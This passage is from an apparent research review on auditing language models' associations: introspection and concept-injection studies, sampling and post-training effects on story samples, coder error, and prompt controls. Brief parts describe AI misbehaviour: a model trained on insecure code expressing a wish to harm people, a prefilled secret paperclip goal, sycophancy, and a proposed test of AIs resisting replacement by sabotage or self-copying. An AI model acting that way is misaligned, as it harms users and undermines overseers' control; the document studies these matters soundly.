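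Where a model stores its learned preferences seems to affect how well it can report them. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the newly trained weights layer by layer, they found that the later version depended on layers five or six positions earlier than the early version did. The smaller Qwen3-14B normally failed to report its preferences, but its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suggest that the model already has machinery for putting information into words, and that a preference has to be stored early enough for this machinery to use it.

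To test for grounding, the researchers made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then computed the cosine between the two sets of estimates, which averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. An intervention also supported the idea that choosing and reporting share a cause. The researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the training's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts for the same recovery.

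This method could eventually help assess reports that nobody can check against behaviour, because it doesn't depend on what a report says. It isn't ready to certify a single model, since the two groups' scores overlap. The main comparison is also confounded, because all 32 accurate models were built on the same late version of Qwen3-32B and all 32 inaccurate ones on the same early version. Other differences between the versions could contribute to the gap in scores.

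Atkinson and colleagues point out that a model with accurate reports and a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but come from a separate mechanism. For example, a model could link nurses with women and have separately learned to say that language models make this link. If someone changed the link, the model would still give the same report, which would now be false.

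### Reading labels made from hidden states

Some researchers have tried to test reports of internal states directly. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) ran a model on sentences about moral and immoral acts and sorted the sentences into two groups according to the hidden states they produced in the model. They then showed the model sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. They took correct labeling as evidence that the model could monitor its own activations.

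Singh and colleagues show that the model could have succeeded from the sentences alone. Some of the labels came from a probe trained to detect immoral acts, so they largely matched the meaning of the text. When the researchers shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, the probe still defined a direction in the hidden states, but one unrelated to meaning. The model's accuracy then fell close to what it would get by always giving the more common label. Other labels came from the directions in which the hidden states varied most. For these, a simple classifier given only the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the model.

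They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which models predicted how strongly they held a fact when the prompt contradicted it. The models chose among three labels and were right 42% to 54% of the time. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no information about the contradiction were right 48% to 57% of the time.

The classifier results weaken the case for access more than the shuffled-label results do. A model that can monitor its hidden states may still struggle to learn an arbitrary direction from a few examples, so failing the shuffled version doesn't show that a model lacks access. But if a classifier without access does just as well on the original task, success on that task isn't evidence of access.

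### Detecting an injected concept

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text stays the same and only the hidden states change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey steered the model with a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry". A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, so that it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text.

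At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The same vectors also didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model afterwards called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the vector for "bread" before the word appeared, the model accepted it as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier hidden states as well as on the text. This also means a researcher can plant the intention that a model claims to have had.

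A success rate of 20% with no false alarms needs explaining, but injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found this in small open models, where injection raised the score of "yes" over "no" by the same amount for control questions as for the question about injected thoughts.

In larger models, this bias explains only part of the results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. At one setting, Qwen under injection agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injected thought, and neither model reported an injection when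 there was none. At many other layers, however, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself.

The models were much worse at naming the thought. Across layers, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of usable answers but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. When it named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. Some correct guesses may come from the steering, which makes a model more likely to mention the concept whether or not it has detected anything. These problems limit the method's value for studying associations, because the researcher needs to know which concept is active.

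Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often labelled these trials as injections. This was defensible, since the prompt did push a concept on them and the only other answer was that nothing had happened. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

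### How models produce these reports

Studies of mechanisms have shown that detecting an injected concept can involve more than a general tendency to say yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to two sets of features, or patterns in the model's activations. "Gate" features make the model answer no by default. An injection activates "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits the apple results.

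Post-training can make these reports more accurate. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to tell the difference appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse responses. But post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction responsible for refusals from the post-trained Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial that it detects anything is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there. The prompt also matters, since asking for a story scene in which an AI reports its internal state led the model to make up detections.

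Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked three smaller models which of ten tokens had received an injection, or whether none had. The models named the right token 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. The researchers then studied attention heads, the units that make up the attention mechanism. Gate heads influenced whether the model reported an injection, and router heads influenced which token it named. When the two groups received activations from injections at different tokens, the model usually named the token that the router heads indicated.

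These results show that the reports depend on the injection through identifiable parts of the model, but not that a model can inspect its hidden states in general. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They disturbed one of nine sentences in the base model OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which one it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time, but a linear probe on its hidden states was right 99.1% of the time. Early in training, the probe had already reached 98.3% while the model's answers were at chance. Even in an untrained network, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, well above chance.

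A strong disturbance evidently leaves an obvious trace, and the model may only have to learn to read it out. Accuracy also depends on where the disturbance is injected. When Rubin and colleagues injected it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the trained model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. An ordinary association, such as the one between "nurse" and "woman", is part of normal processing and may not leave such an obvious trace.

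### Useful reports that aren't introspection

Singh and colleagues accept that injection experiments test privileged access, since the text contains no sign of the injection. They argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires a second-order representation, meaning a representation of something about the model's own representations. A model relies on its hidden states when it labels a film review as positive, as it does for every task, but nobody would call that introspection. A simple program could also print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state exceeded a limit. Its reports would be accurate, and nobody could make equally accurate reports from the text alone, but the program would not represent those states as its own.

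Reports alone can't distinguish such a program from a model that monitors itself. Researchers need experiments for which the two explanations predict different results, and evidence from inside the model. Self-simulation is ambiguous in the same way, because a model that computes "Fuji" and extracts a letter needs privileged access but no representation of the process.

Zou and colleagues use a less demanding standard. They count a model's detection of an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change, the influence is internal, and the report doesn't just translate the change directly into an answer. By this standard, anomaly detection can be a form of introspection rather than a rival explanation.

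For many purposes, it doesn't matter which standard is right. The simple program would still be a useful alarm. Plunkett and colleagues propose using self-reports as hypotheses for researchers to test. An accurate report of the weights behind a decision helps an auditor whether or not the model represents those weights as its own. Privileged access matters more, because it determines whether the report adds anything to what an outsider could have guessed. An auditor who asks a model whether it links nurses with women should therefore also ask a different model to predict what the first one's stories would show. If the second model's prediction is just as accurate, the first model's answer may reflect only general knowledge about language models.

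## Do samples show the model's associations or the sampling method?

To check a model's account of its own stories, an auditor has to collect stories and count how often an association appears. The count depends on the model's probabilities, but also on how software selects tokens from them, how many different prompts the auditor uses, and who or what reads the stories. Any of these other factors can hide an association or make a weak one look strong.

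### Temperature and top-p

Before drawing a token, the software usually adjusts the model's probabilities with a setting called temperature, or $T$. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 doesn't change the model's probabilities. A lower temperature favours tokens that were already likely, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding).

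Suppose the nurse's gender in a story depends on one token, for which the model gives "woman" 0.6 and "man" 0.4.

| Temperature | Share of women |
|---|---|
| 2 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| Greedy choice | 100% |

Every row uses the same weights and prompt. A researcher who knew the temperature could calculate the 0.6 from any row except the last, but only if the gender depended on a single choice between two tokens.

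A character's gender often depends on which name the model samples. Suppose that, when naming a nurse, the model gives "Emma", "Sarah" and "Maria" a probability of 0.2 each and "James" 0.4. At a temperature of 1, 60% of the sampled nurses are women. That share falls to 43% at 0.5 and 9% at 0.2, and under greedy decoding every nurse is James. A low temperature increases the lead of the most likely token, which may not belong to the most likely gender.

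Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to at least $p$, and rescales those probabilities to total 100%. Suppose that after "The nurse felt" the model gives "tired" 55%, "calm" 37% and "afraid" 8%. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps only "tired" and "calm", which total 92%, so it never samples "afraid" after this phrase, however many stories the researcher collects.

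The cut-off can also distort comparisons between groups. If the figures for a doctor are 52%, 37% and 11%, the first two total only 89%, so "afraid" stays in. The stories would show fear in 0% of nurses and 11% of doctors, although the model's probabilities differ by three points. This cut-off is common in research. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a large study of repetition in models' answers, used a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1 for its main results.

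### A hundred stories from five prompts

The usual confidence interval for a share assumes that the stories are independent. Stories from the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so each extra one adds less information than an independent story would. The within-prompt correlation, $\rho$, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if every story from a given prompt has the same result. With $n$ stories in total and $m$ from each prompt, the equivalent number of independent stories is

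$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 5 prompts, 20 stories from each and a correlation of 0.3, the 100 stories are equivalent to 100/6.7, or about 15, independent ones. If 60% of the nurses are women, the margin of error is about 25 points instead of the 10 that 100 independent stories would give. Sampling more from the same five prompts hardly helps, because even a million stories would be equivalent to no more than 5/0.3, or about 17, independent ones. One story from each of 100 prompts would be equivalent to the full 100.

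To make a model's answers more varied, new prompts have to differ in wording, not just in formatting. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave four models five open-ended survey tasks, 200 times per condition. They measured the spread of the answers by entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, in nats. Paraphrasing the prompt from call to call raised entropy by 0.98 nats on average, equivalent to multiplying the number of equally common answers by about 2.7. Superficial changes that left the meaning alone raised it by 0.01 nats.

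A very large sample can therefore be weak evidence about prompts in general. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, but used only five prompts, all close variants of "Write a story." At least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. That figure is very precise for those five prompts. Hamilton and Mimno mention similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but their figures don't measure how much the rate varies between kinds of request. Menz and colleagues' 500 nurse stories per model, from 100 differently worded prompts, are a better basis for generalising. With a correlation of 0.3 between stories from the same prompt, they would be equivalent to about 227 independent stories.

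### How post-training narrows the output

At a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, samples follow the model's own probabilities. In a chatbot, post-training has already changed those probabilities, often concentrating them on a few responses. Researchers call this mode collapse.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on eight underspecified prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting," using 50 completions per prompt sampled at a temperature of 1. For all eight prompts, the post-trained model's most common topic appeared in a larger share of its completions than the base model's did, and the post-trained model covered fewer topics.

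The post-trained model also seems to select a topic before it writes anything. G. and Lindsey started its answer for it with words such as "Haggis is". The rest of the answer had higher entropy when the prompt left the food open than when it specified haggis, as if the opening conflicted with a topic the model had already selected. The base model showed the opposite pattern. Fifty completions from a post-trained model may therefore nearly all repeat the same choice of topic.

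The narrowing is strongest when the model writes as the assistant and continues its own text. In Llama 3.1 70B's own chat answers, the median entropy per token was 0.02 nats, about the same as when one token has a probability of 99.7%. On ordinary web text without a chat template, it was 1.74 nats. These two cases differ in several ways, but the model also had lower entropy on its own answers than on other models' answers to the same questions in the same format. These results fit Kwon and Zou's finding that models write about a wider range of things without the chat template.

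Jang and colleagues followed the narrowing through the stages of post-training. Their prompts stated a distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asked for one draw from it. GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. For OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released every stage, they measured the total variation distance between the requested and actual distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap:

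| Stage of OLMo 2 | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example responses | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences between responses | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

More training doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further training on code, but no instruction training, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. The instruction-trained version scored 0.540. These figures can't be used to correct the nurse count, because following an instruction to answer at random is different from expressing an association. But they show that a post-trained model can turn a 70/30 split into 100/0 before any sampling setting applies. On some of the tasks, GPT-4o's top two options were 14 nats apart. Restoring a 70/30 split would require a temperature of nearly 17, and the developer's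 interface allows at most 2.

*Verbalized Sampling* (2026) traces part of the narrowing to the people who rate responses during post-training. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness, raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful, where "typical" means more probable under a base model. If several responses $y$ to a prompt $x$ are equally good, ideal training on such ratings gives

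$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability, $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and $\beta$ is how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. This formula has the same form as the temperature formula, with $T = 1/\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 2, a base model's 60/40 split between women and men becomes 69/31 after post-training. A researcher who then samples at a temperature of 0.5 gets 84% women.

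According to this formula, post-training increases the lead of whichever option was already ahead and never changes the order of the options. The lighthouse stories are hard to reconcile with the formula. Hamilton and Mimno found "Elias" about 900 times more often in the models' stories than in recent novels, and it was also rare in web text. In OLMo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in the first stage of post-training and 10.9% in the last, so the later stages may have favoured these stories for some reason other than typicality. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models learn to avoid the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories. Stories from a base model could show whether the lighthouse was already the favourite before post-training, but they collected none.

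An older study gives similar evidence. Pohl describes how Nina Beguš, a researcher at UC Berkeley, compared 250 human-written stories with 80 AI-written ones, all about someone who falls in love with an artificial human. The AI stories repeated one plot with slight changes, but a quarter of GPT-4's stories had same-sex love interests, compared with 7% of the human ones. Beguš attributed this to developers' choices during alignment. The estimate for GPT-4 is rough because a quarter of its stories is at most 20 of the 80 AI stories.

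### How repetitive are the answers?

Jiang and colleagues measured repetition on a larger scale by having 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They turned the answers into vectors and compared them by cosine similarity. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models' answers were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

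How much repetition this represents depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 as the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, but the current version of their paper describes this as only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, calculated from the same models' answers. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains even with this baseline.

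Neither study has a human baseline. People have long compared time to a river, and they might also give repetitive answers when asked for a metaphor. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares models with people on opinion surveys. For three of the four small post-trained models it tested, answers to the median question were about one-third to two-thirds as diverse as human answers. Multiple-choice opinions are very different from stories, but the result makes it less likely that the narrowing just accurately copies human habits.

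### Is a narrow default an association?

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, using prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story." Most of the 11,800 stories shared one plot, in which someone in a small town or village solves a minor problem by reviving tradition and bringing the community together. Titles also repeated within countries. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories were called "The Whispering Pines", and fourteen of the American ones were called "The Last Train Home". Rettberg and Wigers found that the content started to repeat after about ten stories per country.

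The model links this plot with story requests in general, not with Norway, since it writes the same plot for Ghana and the United States. The differences between the stories are better evidence of what it associates with each country. Palestinian stories almost always have an olive tree, Norwegian ones have forest spirits, and American ones have trains and nothing supernatural.

The samples may not even show that the model associates the plot with story requests in general, because every prompt used the same template. Rettberg and Wigers included the word "potential" because without it the model had often summarised existing novels. When they later dropped the word, the model usually wrote each story in the country's language. They leave open whether the prompt also made the plots similar.

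A default can hide other associations as well. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied characters' names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. They measured concentration as the probability that two characters drawn at random share a name:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i (c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $c_i$ is the number of characters with name $i$ and $N$ is the total number of characters. With ordinary prompts it averaged 7.3%, about the same as if each model had only 14 equally common names. When the researchers banned the most overused names, the models started to overuse new ones. Jang and colleagues saw the same thing with numbers. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

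So a model's favourite may be only slightly more probable than the next option, and its frequency in the samples is weak evidence of the size of that gap. Likewise, the 97 women in the nurse stories are weak evidence of how much more probable a woman was. Banning the favourite reveals the model's second choice, but the frequency of that choice is also weak evidence of how much more probable it was than the remaining options.

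### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes another way to uncover the alternatives, which is to ask the model for several responses, say five, together with their probabilities. A model that always tells the same coffee joke when asked for a single joke then has to produce four others. Stories scored 22.2 out of 100 for diversity with an ordinary prompt and 34.7 with this method, on a scale based on the similarity of the responses. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates that the method recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

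Most of the improvement may come from asking for a list. Stories requested several at a time, without probabilities, already scored 29.6. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage from adding probabilities. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with a plain list and 87.2% with probabilities, while a small Llama model covered 92.4% with a plain list and 93.8% with probabilities.

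Schaeffer and colleagues' data also suggest that lists reveal alternatives that single answers miss. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but there were 37 different comparisons, 26 of which appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors.

Asking a model for a list changes the task. A model asked for five stories about nurses may include a man because a good list has variety, even if it would never write about a male nurse when asked for one story. And even if the lists are as diverse as the base model's output, they may not contain the same associations in the same proportions.

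The probabilities a model states may also reflect what it knows about the world rather than its own tendencies when it writes. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. Its estimates had an average distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated people in turn. Asking directly is therefore the better way to learn what a model knows about public opinion. But a model that gives 88% as the share of nurses who are women may only be reporting a labour statistic.

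### Reading the probabilities directly

A researcher with access to the model's probabilities doesn't need to sample to study a single choice. One run on "The nurse put down the phone because" gives the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word, with no sampling error and no effect of temperature. Estimating a 60% share to within three percentage points by sampling would take about 1,000 independent stories.

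Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's next-word probabilities directly with asking the model about them in words. In the direct method, they gave a model the beginning "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". In the prompting method, they quoted the beginning and asked which word was most likely to come next. If a model's answers matched its probabilities perfectly, both methods would give the same result.

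Hu and Levy compared worded questions with direct readouts of probabilities in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The direct readouts generally showed equal or better knowledge of grammar and plausibility, and the two methods agreed less as the question became less like ordinary next-word prediction. They concluded that failing a worded question isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) used the same contrast to argue that extra demands hide what smaller models can do. These models are old, and current ones answer questions far better, but a worded question still measures something different from a probability.

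Direct readouts also keep information that samples lose. If two options are 14 nats apart, the less likely one would turn up about once in 1.2 million samples. A researcher can still read its probability directly and check whether it is higher for nurses than for plumbers.

Readouts have their own weaknesses. The researcher has to choose which words to compare and where in the text to compare them. If "she" has a probability of 0.03 and "he" 0.02, the split is 60/40, but other continuations have 95% of the probability. The researcher also usually writes the text, and G. and Lindsey's results suggest that a post-trained model's probabilities differ between its own text and someone else's. One solution is to let the model write many stories, stop each one just before the nurse's gender becomes clear, and average the probabilities at that point. This keeps the model's own context and removes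 the noise from sampling the word that reveals the gender.

Reading token probabilities directly requires access that many developers don't offer. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed the ability to obtain arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Like probes, this method reveals only links that the researcher has thought to look for.

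### When another model codes the stories

Nobody wants to read 11,800 stories, so researchers often have a model label them. If the true share of stories with some trait is $p$, the share that the labels show is

$$q = s\,p + f(1-p),$$

where $s$ is the proportion of real cases that the coder finds and $f$ is the proportion of other stories that it labels wrongly. Suppose 8% of stories have an anxious nurse, the coder finds 90% of them, and it wrongly labels 5% of the rest. The result is 12%. If there were no anxious nurses at all, it would still be 5%.

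Comparing groups removes this error only if the coder has the same error rates for each group. Suppose 10% of women and 10% of men in the stories are anxious, and the coder correctly identifies 90% of them in each group. If it also wrongly labels 10% of the non-anxious women as anxious, but only 3% of the non-anxious men, it will report anxiety in 18% of women and about 12% of men. The coder's stereotype has created the difference. Sampling more stories would make this false difference look more certain.

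Accuracy on a balanced test set can also be misleading, as Lilienfeld and colleagues warned about projective tests. Hamilton and Mimno trained a classifier to find fiction in OLMo 3's training data. On a test set that was half fiction, it found 98% of the fiction, and 75% of the passages it labelled as fiction really were. With the same error rates on a collection that was only 10% fiction, only about 25% of the passages it labelled as fiction would be. Some of the 78,958 "stories" in the post-training data may therefore not be stories. If so, the published share understates how common the lighthouse words were in the real ones.

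Rettberg and Wigers used gpt-4o-mini to name the main character of each story and to write a 50-word summary. The full stories were too long for their sentiment classifier, which was trained on tweets and had no category for neutral text, so they ran it on the summaries. The sentiment results therefore reflect how gpt-4o-mini summarises as well as how it writes stories. Their account of the plots is better supported because they also closely read the stories from four countries and samples from many others.

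The rules for coding answers can matter as much as errors. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the effective number of metaphors for time, meaning the number of equally common metaphors that would give the same entropy. It was 6.23 when they included answers that offered several metaphors and 1.86 when they counted only answers that committed to one. In another test, when they reworded the prompt to ask for originality, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share of answers that the coder couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of the apparent gain in variety could come from excluding those unclassifiable answers.

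Human coding has limits too, especially for traits such as warmth or nervousness. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each example and found that model judges matched the human ratings less well on examples where the raters disagreed. For such traits, a study needs several human readers and must report how often they agree.

### What a study has to report

Responses that don't contain a story also affect the result. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), which counts the distinct solutions that models find, keeps incorrect, empty, refused and truncated responses in the denominator. A study of associations should at least report how many responses in each group had no story, since refusals are missing data.

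| What to report | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and whether it is a base or post-trained model | Whether post-training could have produced the default |
| Full prompts, including the chat template and any standing instructions | Whether a single word or the chat format shaped the stories |
| Number of prompts, samples per prompt, and an interval that allows for clustering | How many independent stories the sample is worth |
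| Temperature, top-p, other cut-offs and maximum length, as numbers | Whether a share is close to the model's own probability |
| Refused, empty and truncated responses for each group | Whether the groups lost different kinds of stories |
| The coder, its instructions, and its error rates for each group against human readers | Whether a difference comes from the stories or the labels |

Writing "default settings" in the fourth row is not enough, because defaults differ between providers and can change. Part of the study is also worth repeating at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut-off. An association that appears only at lower temperatures is a weak tendency that the sampling rule has magnified, and one that appears only without the cut-off is one that top-p was excluding.

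## Does the model respond to the topic, the instruction or the suspected test?

Researchers can report every sampling setting and still misread a model's stories, because a prompt contains more than a topic. Suppose a researcher asks for stories about a nurse's bad day at work, and most of the nurses are anxious. The model may associate nurses with anxiety, but the anxiety could also come from the request for a bad day or from the convention that main characters face some trouble. The model may also write the nurse differently if it recognises a stereotype test. Researchers need a separate control for each of these explanations.

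### Associations that the instruction supplies

A model that follows instructions will write something negative about any group when asked to, so its compliance is not by itself a sign of bias. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which a model is asked to continue "The Chamar person entered the temple and" with negative sentiment. (Chamars belong to a caste that others in India long treated as untouchable.) The model complies, and the paper takes this as a sign that it is still biased.

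The request doesn't explain everything in the continuation, though. If, under the same request, the model writes that the Chamar person is turned away at the door but that a Brahmin, a member of the priestly caste, trips on the steps, the difference comes from the groups. Researchers can control for the request by giving every group the same instruction and comparing the content, ideally with neutral and positive versions of the instruction as well. Pan and colleagues made such a comparison and found that requests for difficulties produced communication problems for Asian characters in particular.

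An instruction can also make a difference between groups look larger without strengthening the association. Suppose a neutral prompt produces anxiety in 10% of nurses and 5% of plumbers, and a negative prompt produces it in 60% and 40%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 20. The odds ratio gives a different picture:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}$$

The association between anxiety and nurses is 2.11 under the neutral prompt and 2.25 under the negative one. The negative prompt made anxiety much more common for everyone but hardly changed how strongly it was associated with nurses.

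Some instructions explicitly call for a stereotyped answer. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tasks, the model writes short profiles of two people from different groups and then assigns them to two roles "based on common societal perceptions". A model that can identify those perceptions should give the stereotyped answer even if it would never apply them without being told to. A researcher could delete the phrase and see whether the assignments change.

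*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it express a desire to harm people. When researchers used the same code but changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the broader misbehaviour didn't appear. Marks and colleagues explain that insecure code is evidence of malice only if nobody asked for it. Auditors should likewise give less weight to a stereotype that the prompt requested than to one that the model added.

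Wording can also matter when a prompt makes no such request. *Ask Don't Tell*, an April 2026 paper listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, found that the phrasing of a user's message affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. "Why are nurses so anxious?" and "Are nurses anxious?" are therefore different tests of the same topic.

### Associations that come with a genre or a role

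Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author. By learning to predict text, a base model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, but it clarifies what a model's story can be evidence of.

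An author can write a murderer without approving of murder, and a cruel character in a model's story is weak evidence that the Assistant will be cruel. But if the prompt asks for a villain and specifies nothing else, only the cruelty comes from the request, and the model supplies the villain's nationality, job and accent.

Roles cause the most trouble when researchers study what a model associates with itself. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and began its private reasoning with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is a standard example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged it. The inserted words implied that a secret goal existed, and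 the model took the goal itself from the role of an AI.

The output is good evidence that the model links AI systems that have secret goals with paperclips, but very poor evidence that Claude wants paperclips. To distinguish this association from an actual goal, a researcher could put the same words into the reasoning of a banker or a nurse to see how much of the answer depends on the role. They could also run the original question without those words to see whether any secret goal appears.

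A two-by-two experiment could test whether science-fiction plots affect text outside fiction. In every prompt, an AI system would learn that a successor with different values is about to replace it. Half of the prompts would use dramatic language and half plain language. Within each half, some would ask for a science-fiction story and the others for a realistic prediction of what happens next. The researcher would count the responses in which the AI resists, for instance by sabotaging its replacement or copying itself elsewhere.

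If the stories contain more resistance than the predictions, that would show only that the model has learned the familiar plot in which an AI resists being replaced. It would be more interesting if dramatic prompts led to predictions with more resistance than plain prompts did, because the wording of fiction would then be changing text that is supposed to be factual. The design also needs a version about a human employee, since characters in stories may resist being replaced whether or not they are AIs. Even a strong result would concern what the model predicts about an AI, which could differ from what the model does when it is being replaced itself.

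For ordinary topics, a much simpler control is to keep the subject and change the genre. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 pairs of prompts, covering 90 topics, such as a teacher, in five wordings each. The prompts in each pair differ only in whether they ask for a "story" or an "explanation". Two other models rated the texts written from these prompts from 1 to 5 on several properties of narrative. The prominence of characters averaged 4.05 in Llama 3.1 8B's stories and 1.78 in its explanations. For Gemma 2 2B, the averages were 3.80 and 2.17.

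Liu and colleagues' pairs would suit an audit of stereotypes, although that wasn't what they were studying. If a model describes nurses as anxious in stories and calm in explanations, storytelling is probably responsible for the anxiety. But an explanation may not describe an individual nurse, which would leave no gender or mood to count. A duty roster or a news report would be a better comparison because both need named people.

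The same study suggests that an auditor could also control genre inside the model. Liu and colleagues found features, or patterns of activation, that were more active in narrative text, and switched them off. With the character features off, Llama answered a request for a story about repairing a bicycle with "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience". Averaged over the prompts, switching off all the narrative features lowered Llama's character score by 1.53 points, compared with 0.06 for the same number of random features. An auditor could use this method to check whether the model still makes the nurse a woman when its narrative features are off. But the intervention made the models worse at choosing sensible endings for stories, and it tends to remove the characters whose traits the auditor wants to count.

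### Why a cue needs no motive

Orne's volunteers wanted the experiment to succeed. A cue can change a language model's answers even without such a wish, because the cue is part of the prompt $x$, and the probability of every response depends on $x$. If text that looks like a questionnaire about prejudice usually continues with even-handed answers, a prompt that looks like one makes even-handed answers more likely. Post-training can strengthen this effect by rewarding even-handed answers to such prompts.

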